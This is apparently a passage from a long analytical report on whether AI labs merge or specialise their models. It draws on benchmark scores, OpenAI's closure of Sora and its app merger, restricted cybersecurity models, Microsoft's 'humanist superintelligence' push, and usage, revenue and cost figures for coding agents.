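| SWE-Bench Pro (changing existing software) | 57.7% | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 75.1% | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 75.0% | 74.0% | 47.3% |
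| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 82.7% | 77.3% | 65.8% |
| GDPval (professional work) | 83.0% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
| Investment-banking spreadsheets | 87.3% | 79.3% | 68.4% |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 56.0% | 54.0% | 59.5% |

SWE-Bench Pro gives a model an existing program and a description of a fault or missing feature, then runs tests on the model's changes. The public version has 731 problems, so GPT-5.4's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex is about seven problems. In Terminal-Bench, a model works by typing commands. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* mentions software engineering and system configuration among the tasks in a version after 2.0. Version 2.0 itself has only 89 tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed about two fewer than GPT-5.3-Codex. Differences this small could easily be chance, so for practical purposes the merged model was as good at programming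 as the specialised one.

GDPval covers 44 occupations and tests models on finished work, such as a sales presentation, an accounting spreadsheet or a staff schedule for an urgent-care clinic. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work matched or beat a professional's. GPT-5.4's 12.1-point lead on GDPval is much too large to dismiss.

The scores can't establish that merging the two lines improved office work by 12 points without making programming worse. GPT-5.4 was newer than both of the other models, and OpenAI didn't say whether all three started from the same base or how much computation it spent on each. It did say it had worked particularly on improving spreadsheets, presentations and documents, which might have helped just as much in a model with no special training in programming.

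Test settings also affect scores. OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7% on OSWorld. The score rose to 74.0%, with no further training, when the model could see screenshots at their original resolution. That 9.3-point gain is much larger than GPT-5.4's 1-point lead on the same test. On GDPval, GPT-5.4 also ran with slightly more reasoning effort than GPT-5.2.

OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of the effect of merging. That would require training a copy of GPT-5.4's base model only for programming and comparing it with the merged version at the same cost.

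GPT-5.3-Codex was supposedly the programming model, yet it equalled GPT-5.2 on professional work, beat it by 11 points on banking spreadsheets, and was far better at using a computer. Some of that is probably because it was newer. But a model that good at office work was hardly narrow, and the two lines must have overlapped heavily before OpenAI merged them. This fits Ngo's argument that many tasks use the same abilities. At financial research, though, the older GPT-5.2 beat both GPT-5.3-Codex and the merged model.

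GPT-5.4 also partly addressed the problem Li and colleagues found when they gave agents too many tools. Developers had been putting a full description of every tool into each request. GPT-5.4 can instead start with a short list and look up a tool's description when it needs it. On 250 tasks with 36 collections of tools available, this cut token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged. The feature therefore made a large set of tools cheaper to offer, but didn't make the agent better at using them.

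### The same decision at other labs

Anthropic built reasoning into its main model instead of creating a separate line of reasoning models. Twelve days after Altman's post, it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer immediately or reason first. Developers could limit how much it reasoned. In its announcement, Anthropic argued that people use one brain for both quick replies and deep reflection, so reasoning should be part of a lab's main model. Carlsmith warned about this kind of analogy, but in this case OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all ended up taking a similar approach. Anthropic had also added computer use to an existing general model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024.

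Google tested reasoning in an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash at the end of 2024. When it announced Gemini 2.5 in March 2025, it said it would build reasoning into all its models from then on. But in October 2025 it released a separate model for computer use, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, built from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and advertised its speed and accuracy in operating web browsers. In its Gemini 3 guide, Google told developers they no longer needed a separate model for computer use.

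DeepSeek has merged its models twice. In September 2024 it combined its chat and coding models in DeepSeek-V2.5. It then released a separate reasoning model, R1. In August 2025 it replaced both R1 and its chat model with DeepSeek-V3.1, which had a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. DeepSeek said the new model reached answers faster than R1 and was better at using tools, and called it a first step towards agents.

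DeepSeek's technical report on its next major model, V3.2, describes how the developers trained separate specialist models from the same base, for fields including mathematics, programming and web search. They used these specialists, which customers never see, to generate training examples for the final general model. A lab can therefore rely heavily on specialisation during development and still release a single model.

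Alibaba's Qwen models are the best evidence that labs have not moved steadily towards merging. Qwen3, released in April 2025, combined thinking and non-thinking modes so that users could choose how much reasoning to use on each task. Three months later Alibaba went back to training a separate model for each mode. The Qwen team said it had decided to do this after talking to users, to get the best possible quality.

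Quality did improve. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, the new non-thinking model scored 70.3%, while the combined model had scored 24.7% with its thinking mode off. But Alibaba had also changed the training, so the split may not explain the gain. The comparison between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex has the same weakness, though there the merged model did better. Almost every new release is better than the last, whether the lab has merged two lines or split one. In February 2026, Alibaba put both modes back into one model with Qwen3.5.

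### General models for different uses

With GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI continued the merger of model lines it had begun with GPT-5.4. By late November, however, it was offering a range of models around Astra.

| Use | Model | Relation to the main models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents for office work and programming | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Main models |
| Chat, paid plans | GPT-6.2 | Version of GPT-6.2 Sol |
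| Chat, free plan | GPT-6 Luna | Cheaper tier |
| Voice | GPT-Live-1.1 | Not stated |
| Legal work | Astra for Law | GPT-6.2 Astra with added instructions and legal search |
| Security testing | GPT-6 Cyber | Further training of GPT-6 Astra |
| Life sciences | GPT-Rosalind | Not stated |

OpenAI introduced the Sol, Terra and Luna tiers with GPT-5.6 in July and added Astra in September. The tiers differ mainly in price and ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. On a test of software changes, Sol came within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. On a broader index, Astra scored 62 at an average cost of $4.00 per task, and Sol scored 57 at $1.01, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

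Astra and Sol both write software, fill in spreadsheets and answer questions, so these tiers aren't evidence of specialisation by subject. Even a lab that believed completely in general models would want a cheap one, for the reasons explained with the break-even formula.

The separate chat models are harder to interpret. When GPT-6 Sol and Luna launched in Codex and in Work, ChatGPT's mode for office tasks, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) stated that they were separate from the models in Chat. OpenAI also adjusted a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation and left the version in Work and Codex unchanged.

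Exame's *ChatGPT fica melhor em ler fotos e comparar preços com GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports OpenAI's results for the new chat model, which followed difficult instructions 78.1% of the time, up from 62.5% for GPT-6, and scored 71.7% on understanding images, up from 47.4%. Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2* reports that the model's score for going along with users who have a legitimate reason to depart from OpenAI's default rules fell from 60.6% to 48.6%. For example, it is more likely to add the other side uninvited when someone asks it to argue one side of a controversial question. OpenAI compared the new model with the previous chat model, so the scores don't show how it differs from the GPT-6.2 Sol in Work.

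OpenAI's explanation for an earlier version, the chat model based on GPT-5.6 Sol, was that it had optimised the model for everyday chats. Someone who asks whether it will rain on the way home wants two sentences, while someone who hands over a large programming job wants the model to keep working for hours. The split between the two general models seems to depend on how much people expect the model to do by itself, since they ask both about all kinds of subjects. The division isn't clean, because the chat models can also search the web and use other tools.

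Astra for Law is specialised by subject, but only lightly. Mint's *ChatGPT 6.2 Astra* describes it as the general model with an index for searching legal sources and instructions on legal reasoning and writing. OpenAI reports that it scores higher than ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra on a test of 120 legal assignments. Nothing in Mint's description requires different weights, so OpenAI can presumably move the index and instructions to a better general model when one arrives and avoid most of the cost of retraining a specialist.

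### Dangerous skills in restricted models

OpenAI has specialised most clearly in cybersecurity, and safety is one of its main reasons. The company rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in this area, meaning that with suitable tools the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. The public version will review code and fix weaknesses but refuses to write working attacks, which professional security testers need to check whether a weakness is real.

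OpenAI therefore trains separate models for them. It built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol and offered it only to approved customers. *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* (Shivam, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%. Most of that gap presumably reflects how often each model refuses such requests.

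Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, also seems to be more skilled than the general model it came from, GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most security tasks, including those Astra did not refuse. OpenAI has published scores for both generations on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a specified weakness into a working attack.

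| Generation | General model | Cyber version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 30.3% (Sol) | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 | 42.4% (Astra) | 48.5% |

Specialising added 1.8 points in the first generation and 6.1 in the second, while moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added more, at 12.1. The general GPT-6 Astra scores 10 points higher than the older cyber model. OpenAI published these scores in separate announcements, so the settings may not match exactly, but the result is similar to the one in programming contests, where the newer general model o3 overtook the specialised o1-ioi.

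A restricted product doesn't have to be a separate model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so Anthropic maintains one model and controls who can use all of its abilities. OpenAI does something similar for approved defenders who only need its general models. The existence of a restricted version is therefore weak evidence that specialised training was worthwhile, and GPT-6 Cyber's lead over GPT-6 Astra is better evidence.

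Controlling access only works if the lab keeps the weights to itself. The Chinese lab Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%. Most of the skill survived, probably because repairing software takes much of the same knowledge as attacking it. Removing one skill is hard because of the same overlap between skills that makes merging models attractive.

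### A changing family of general models

Labs seem to develop families of general models, within which they repeatedly split off separate models and merge them back. Reasoning, programming and computer use each began in a separate model at one or more labs and later became part of the main one. Developing a new skill separately is sensible because a team can change its own model quickly without risking the product that everyone else uses. Once the skill works, keeping two lines means the lab has to train, test and serve both.

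Other divisions are likely to last longer. A lab can't merge a cheap model with an expensive one and keep the price low, and OpenAI can't put everything GPT-6 Cyber will do into a public model without giving up the restriction. The split between chat and work versions may or may not last. OpenAI has already merged its instant and reasoning models for chat, and it could merge these too if one model learned to judge which kind of answer a person wanted.

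It is unclear how much of the family shares a base model. OpenAI has confirmed a shared base for its cyber models, as Google did for its computer-use model. But OpenAI hasn't said whether Astra, Sol and Luna come from one pretraining run or several, so they may share a family name without sharing a base.

Ngo's prediction that developers would merge services with overlapping abilities has held up well. So has Drexler's expectation that leading products would keep using several models, since ChatGPT uses at least half a dozen. But most of these are general models that differ in price or conversational style, and only a few are specialized.

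## What labs say and where they put their resources

Labs also describe what they plan to build, and some of those descriptions deserve more weight than others. A mission statement takes almost no effort to publish and is usually vague enough to fit whatever the company does later. A product promise is easier to check, but plans change often. For example, OpenAI released o3 as a standalone model two months after Altman said it wouldn't. Spending is better evidence of what a lab's leaders believe, because a chip running one product can't run another at the same time, but those beliefs may still be wrong.

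In an interview in early 2026, Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, praised Sora, the company's video generator, and hinted that ChatGPT would get its abilities. Seven weeks later, according to Sources' *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, OpenAI announced Sora's closure. It also said that ChatGPT would not generate video.

Labs that are raising capital have a further reason to describe very large markets. Suppose people worldwide earn $50 trillion a year, and an investor sees a 2% chance that a lab will one day take in 1% of that amount annually. The expected revenue is $10 billion a year, five times what the lab would earn from a guaranteed $2 billion a year in sales of software for film-makers. A lab can therefore gain by saying that it will automate most work, even if its leaders think they will probably fail.

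### Stated aims

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires both agency and generality. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) dates the charter to 2018, so autonomy was part of OpenAI's stated aim more than four years before ChatGPT. But the charter names no product, and its goal is so broad that almost any project could count as progress towards it. For example, when OpenAI launched the Sora app, it presented video models as a step towards AI that understands the physical world.

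Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated OpenAI's aim as putting "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". The document uses the words "agency" and "autonomy" to refer to people, not AI. Despite this wording, OpenAI was still interested in autonomous systems. It had just decided to move chips from video to agents, and it published the principles on 26 April, the day the Sora video app went offline.

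*Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, which Google published in May 2025, describes turning the Gemini app into an assistant that can "plan and take action on your behalf, across any device". Google had for years described its game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero as agents, but the new agents would do errands. Project Mariner, a research prototype launched in December 2024, could already work on up to ten tasks at once, such as looking up information and making bookings.

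Anthropic describes Claude as something close to a worker that can spend days on an engineering job, and has a product called Claude Cowork. Its models have been able to use a computer since October 2024.

All three labs want systems that are both general and agentic, but this doesn't show which quality they would give up if they lacked the resources for both. OpenAI had to make a similar choice in 2026.

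### OpenAI drops its "side quests"

During 2025 OpenAI launched the Sora app, the Atlas web browser and shopping features for ChatGPT, and announced a hardware device developed with the designer Jony Ive. Altman compared this to "betting on a series of startups", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026). Some current and former employees told the Wall Street Journal that the company lacked focus and its strategy was hard to follow. Meanwhile, Anthropic was winning programmers and business customers with far fewer products.

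In March 2026 Simo told all of OpenAI's staff, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." The company would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. *OpenAI is building a desktop superapp that combines ChatGPT, Atlas, and Codex* (Thubron, 2026) describes a memo in which Simo wrote that spreading work over too many apps had slowed OpenAI down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted. Simo also said publicly that companies should double down on new bets that start to work, as Codex had.

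OpenAI announced the end of Sora about a week after the meeting. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora's videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. That deal also ended, and no money had changed hands.

Reports differ on OpenAI's main reason for closing Sora. Tangermann's *Slopped Out* summarises a Wall Street Journal account in which the main reason was to free chips for coding and business products, not Sora's bills or copyright problems. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes a similar explanation from Altman, who said the company needed to concentrate its computing on "automated researchers and companies". The article puts more weight on Sora's losses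 and fading popularity.

These accounts are compatible, since a product that uses many chips and earns little is the obvious one to close when chips are scarce. AI Central's *Specializing the Studio* repeats a report that Sora cost $1 million a day to run and earned just over $2 million in total. If the daily cost stayed the same for the about 175 days between the app's launch and the announcement, Sora earned just over one cent for every dollar it cost.

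OpenAI used the freed capacity for new products as well as existing ones. According to Tangermann, the coding and business products were to run on a forthcoming model code-named Spud. That was the base model for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July together with a new agent for office work. Closing Sora therefore moved resources towards agents. It also cost OpenAI a promised investment, which makes it much better evidence of the company's priorities than the charter.

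### The merger of the apps

In March, OpenAI also decided to combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in one desktop "superapp". A spokeswoman quoted in MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* said this would help the research division focus on improving one central product. OpenAI planned to extend Codex to office tasks first, then add ChatGPT and Atlas.

OpenAI released the new app on 9 July with ChatGPT Work, an agent built with Codex technology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that gathers information from a company's files and apps, makes spreadsheets, slides and documents, and can work on a project for hours. It can also run on a schedule, for example by checking a team's messages every week and updating the agenda for the next meeting. Users decide what it can access and when it must ask for approval.

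On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would discontinue Atlas, with a target date of 9 August, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*.

| Product | March 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Its own desktop app | A tab in the new app; the old app closes on 30 January 2027 |
| ChatGPT Work | Not yet released | A tab in the new app, which OpenAI plans to combine with Chat |
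| Codex | Its own desktop app | A separate view in the new app |
| Atlas | Its own browser | Discontinued; the new app has a built-in browser |

The merger was only partial. OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains that Codex kept its own history and still worked the same way. Clubic's *ChatGPT Classic va disparaître au profit de la nouvelle application d'OpenAI* reports that at the end of July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted the new app was a bit of a mess and hoped to remove the Work tab by the end of the year. Brockman defended the merger by saying that the number of Codex users had doubled within days. But OpenAI had just put Codex in front of everyone who installed ChatGPT on a computer, so the increase may reflect that placement more than demand for Codex.

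In early November OpenAI told users that it would test a version of ChatGPT that combines Chat and Work in one interface. Users could discuss an idea and then ask for a finished presentation without switching tabs. Codex will stay separate but share a usage limit with ChatGPT, according to PCQuest's *One ChatGPT window, fewer tabs*. OpenAI has given no date for a general release.

In September OpenAI introduced a more autonomous product called "dots", personal assistants that look for useful things to do without waiting for a request. A dot might find that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the owner approves. In December OpenAI extended dots to more subscribers and regions (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). It also reported that dots had become less likely to ask for permission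 they already had. This fits Branwen's prediction that people will approve steadily fewer individual actions, though dots still check before important ones and their owners approve every purchase.

### More agentic, but narrower in what it makes

OpenAI became more committed to agents in 2026, but it also became less general in one respect, because it closed Sora and stopped offering video. Sora's closure is therefore mixed evidence for a shift toward general-purpose AI.

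OpenAI's agents did become broader. Codex began as a programming tool, but by July more than a million people a week were using it for other work. That gave OpenAI good reason to build an office agent from the same technology. As Barnett's cost argument implies, adapting Codex to spreadsheets was presumably much cheaper than building a new agent from scratch.

In March, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would help people browse for products but would pull back from handling purchases, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*. By December, dots could log in to a shop and pay. An agent that can already use a browser needs little more than a payment method to shop, whereas Sora needed its own model and many chips. This suggests that OpenAI was more willing to keep a service when its main models could provide it, though the company hasn't described its choices that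 way.

OpenAI also kept some of the research behind Sora, and the team moved to simulating the physical world for robotics. In October, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) reported talks about giving Sora to a start-up that makes video tools for film-makers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, Sora's former research lead. If the deal goes ahead, a specialised company will customise and sell Sora, which OpenAI, a general lab, no longer wanted to run.

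Google and xAI kept working on video while OpenAI withdrew, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. Google was pursuing its universal assistant at the same time, so a lab with enough chips and money evidently doesn't have to choose between video and agents.

### Microsoft's case for specialised superintelligence

The most prominent dissent from a large company came from Microsoft, which argued against both generality and agency. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division and co-founded DeepMind, announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that work on particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific", rather than an unlimited entity with a high degree of autonomy.

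Suleyman's examples of specialist models included AI that improves batteries or designs molecules, much as AlphaFold predicts protein structures. According to a news report on LexisNexis, he thought such models could be superhuman while posing "virtually no existential risk whatsoever", and he expected medical superintelligence within two to three years. Bengio's Scientist AI is a different response to existential risk, a system that would know about everything but have no goals.

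The announcement also suited Microsoft commercially, since a company that is behind in general models has an obvious reason to call them the wrong goal. Microsoft had just renegotiated its agreement with OpenAI, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the new team as an attempt to catch up in an expensive race.

A year later, Microsoft's practice had changed more than its stated position. By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, reports that Microsoft was building its own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries, with the long-term mission of becoming self-sufficient. In October Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had a stronger pretrained base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and had trained it with a quarter of the computing. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its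 model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* explains that the comparison was based on internal tests of how well models predict patterns in information. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra the month before, so Microsoft was comparing its model with OpenAI's previous generation. Still, Microsoft had clearly paid for a large general model.

Fine-tuning a general base model for each industry is a reasonable way to make specialised products, and under Barnett's formula it is the better choice when the industries need much of the same knowledge. But it weakens Suleyman's original safety argument. AlphaFold can't plan to gain power because it only represents molecules. A medical model made from a frontier base still contains knowledge about people, money and computers, which fine-tuning on medical records doesn't reliably remove, so its safety would depend much more on limits to its autonomy.

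Suleyman still defends such limits. In September 2026, he rejected AI that sets its own goals and competes with people, and still used the label "humanist superintelligence", as Asianet Newsable reported in *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*. His position rules out very little that OpenAI or Anthropic sells today, because their customers choose the goals. For example, a programming agent that works all night on a job its user assigned could satisfy his rule.

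### Companies that sell models for one field

Isomorphic Labs remains committed to drug design, and video still supports several specialised companies. AI Central reported in August 2026 that Runway's model was the best for camera control and Kling's was strong on complex human movement. Professionals often combine several models in one project. They might use Runway for the opening shots, ByteDance's Seedance for dialogue because it keeps characters consistent between cuts, and Google's Veo for scenes that need matching sound. This is very close to Drexler's picture, with people in charge of combining the services.

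The German company Black Forest Labs has moved the other way. Its founders developed the method behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In July the company introduced FLUX 3, a model trained jointly on images, video, sound and robot actions. A version of it now controls robots that sort parts and handle flexible cables for Audi. Black Forest Labs argues that different kinds of data teach the network about the same physical world, since a sound has to match the event that caused it.

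Black Forest Labs reported that video quality fell by as much as 10% when it added robot actions to the training, then recovered fully after about 3,500 more steps. So the network learned a new kind of task without a lasting loss in video quality, but the company hasn't shown that learning about robots made the videos better. In its own tests, viewers preferred FLUX 3's videos to Runway's in 77% of comparisons, but to Google's Gemini Omni Flash's in only 52%. A start-up can evidently match a much larger lab at video. Having a broad range of skills is no longer unusual, even among companies that began with one medium.

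### Competition, fashion and scarce chips

Labs could have made most of these decisions simply because chips were scarce, even if general agents had no lasting advantage. Suppose a dollar's worth of chip time earns $1.50 when it runs a coding agent and $1.20 when it runs a video service. A company with plenty of chips should run both, but a company with only enough for one should run the agent and close the video service, even though the service is profitable. In March, Axios reported that all the frontier labs were short of processing power. What they cut that spring therefore shows which products earned or promised the most per chip at the time, but not which ones would survive if chips were plentiful.

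If the reported figures are even roughly right, Sora was so far from covering its costs that OpenAI might have closed it even without the shortage, which would then have mainly affected the timing. But OpenAI also runs a free version of ChatGPT, and its leaders could have kept subsidising Sora if they had still expected it to grow. Their decision is good evidence that they had lost confidence in a consumer video app, but weaker evidence about video models for film-makers, who may be willing to pay much more.

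Anthropic already offered its chatbot, coding agent and office agent in one desktop app when OpenAI decided to do the same, and OpenAI's managers openly cited Anthropic's success. The two apps therefore aren't two independent judgements. Copying a competitor is still sensible if that competitor is winning customers, as Anthropic was, and Branwen's argument predicts that agents will spread this way. The copying would be much weaker evidence if OpenAI had only been responding to excitement among investors and commentators.

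Axios links the new strategy to preparations for selling shares to the public. Closing Sora removed a source of copyright complaints and unauthorised videos of public figures, which would have worried investors. A focus on business customers is also easier to explain to investors than a social network of generated clips. But agents also bring legal risks, because nobody yet knows who is liable when one makes an expensive mistake, so a company that only wanted to look safe before a share sale would have had a reason to avoid them.

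Sora is also a reason not to treat a lab's spending as proof that its bet is right. In September 2025 OpenAI thought it might have reached the video equivalent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and it backed that belief with an app, a research team and a great deal of computing, but it withdrew the app less than seven months later. The same leaders then chose agents with similar confidence. Agents have lasted longer, and OpenAI has kept adding to them since March, but all of that spending came while chips were scarce and Anthropic was ahead. Plentiful chips would allow a better test, because labs could then bring back video and other specialised products without taking resources from their agents.

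## What customers use and pay for

Labs' decisions show what their leaders expect to sell, and customers' spending helps test those expectations. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in October 2026 before a planned share sale. The annual totals below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The quarterly totals come from Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), which takes its third-quarter figures from media reports.

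| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |

It is harder to say how much of this revenue came from agents. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) divides the 2025 revenue into about $3.8 billion from usage charges and $789 million from subscriptions. Usage charges cover work as different as repairing software and sorting emails, so this split doesn't show the agents' share. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $1 billion a year by December 2025, about six months after its May release, according to vc.ru's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025). Daily Sabah's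 *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with attracting its business customers, so coding agents probably account for much of the growth since December 2025.

Much of Anthropic's revenue also comes from very few buyers. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* that five unnamed customers supplied about 25% of it, or roughly $8 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Total revenue is therefore a poor guide to how many businesses have found agents worth paying for.

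### Who uses coding agents

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users in early June, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About 20% were knowledge workers other than developers, such as analysts and managers, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. A little over 5% used Codex for hobbies and other personal projects, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026). The remaining 75% or so were developers. If the number of developers grew by 10% a month and the number of knowledge workers by 30%, knowledge workers would outnumber developers in about eight months, though growth from a small base usually slows.

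Someone who isn't a programmer may still use Codex to program. Help Net Security describes product managers who build their own dashboards and designers who make working prototypes without a developer. The share of users who aren't programmers therefore probably overstates the share of work that isn't programming. In India, more than a quarter of requests to Codex are for something other than coding, according to *OpenAI Codex usage in India surges 27-fold since start of 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

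OpenAI's own staff have moved furthest toward using agents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, reports that nearly all of them have switched from chatbots to agents, but notes that every figure comes from OpenAI. OpenAI makes Codex, so its employees don't pay for it and have unusual reasons to use it. Their habits are therefore weak evidence of what customers want.

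Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. About 56% of the sessions consisted of writing, fixing or testing code. Over the seven months, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on data analysis and writing documents rose from about 10% to 20%.

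Each instruction in these sessions led to about ten actions by Claude, such as reading a file or running a command. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. This looks more like Drexler's prediction, that people will keep the strategic decisions and delegate the tactical ones, than Branwen's, that they will gradually stop supervising. But the study left out runs without human involvement, which are a substantial share of activity and where evidence for Branwen's prediction would appear. Another limitation is that the study used a Claude model to classify the decisions.

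Users who knew more about the subject delegated more work at a time. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for experts and five for novices. Agents did not yet replace knowledge of the subject. On tasks of the same kind and value, sessions with users of intermediate or higher expertise reached verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices.

### Delegation and collaboration

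The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, separates automation from augmentation. Automation covers conversations in which Claude does a task with little input, either from one instruction ("translate this document") or with simple feedback ("make it more casual"). Augmentation covers developing a piece of work together, asking Claude to check something, and learning. Anthropic (2026) gives these shares for Claude.ai, its website for individual users, in the January 2026 edition:

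| Date of conversations | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

By February 2026 augmentation had risen slightly to 53%, according to PPC Land. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface (API) delegate much more. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of their use was automation.

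The Claude.ai figures are weak evidence against a move towards delegation, because some programming work was leaving the website for Claude Code, which Anthropic counts with the API. Suppose 45 of 100 conversations on the website are automated, and 20 of those are programming jobs that then move to Claude Code. The website is left with 25 automated conversations out of 80, or 31%, although nobody is delegating less. The API figures are also hard to interpret. In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) found that automation there had fallen sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified.

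Automation is also different from agency. A request to translate a document counts as automated, even though a tool AI could do it in one step. A programmer who spends a day correcting an agent's work may count as collaborating, even if the agent takes hundreds of actions.

The June 2026 edition comes closer to measuring agency by rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than the chat and office products. About two thirds of the difference arose because people left more to Claude on the same kind of task. For example, people writing a blog post typically went through 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office products but gave one instruction in Claude Code. The gap remained when the products used the same model, which is good evidence that agency depends on the product as well as the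 model.

Many people still want answers. In the same report, explanations were the most common result of conversations in the chat and office products, at 17%, followed by documents at 15% and guidance at 11%. Personal conversations produced explanations 25% of the time, recommendations 22%, and documents only 6%. At work, documents were the most common result, at 20%. Karnofsky's tool would suit most of the personal uses well.

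Claude's users aren't typical, so these shares may not apply to other chatbots. About 30% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. A more representative group would probably do less programming and might well ask for advice more often. Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newcomers to revise work with it and less likely to hand over whole tasks, although it had earlier suggested that experience would lead people to delegate.

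### A chat answer and an hour of agent work

Agents raise revenue per user because they make a new call to the model for each step of a job, while a chat answer usually takes one call. Each call also has to include the record of the work so far, because the model doesn't store it between calls.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25 per million output tokens. Suppose it costs $5 per million tokens to read new text and $0.50 per million to read text the provider has stored from an earlier call. A chat answer might involve reading 1,000 tokens and writing 500. An agent that acts every 20 seconds makes 180 calls an hour. If it writes 320 tokens per call, about the average in Claude Code, and rereads a 50,000-token record each time, the costs are as follows.

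| | Chat answer | Hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1 | 180 |
| Tokens read | 1,000 | 9 million |
| Tokens written | 500 | 57,600 |
| Cost of reading | $0.005 | $4.50 |
| Cost of writing | $0.0125 | $1.44 |
| Total | $0.0175 | $5.94 |

The hour of work costs about 340 times as much as the answer, not counting the small cost of reading each new result for the first time. Without the discount for stored text, the hour would cost about $46, so an agent's price depends heavily on how efficiently the provider handles text the model rereads.

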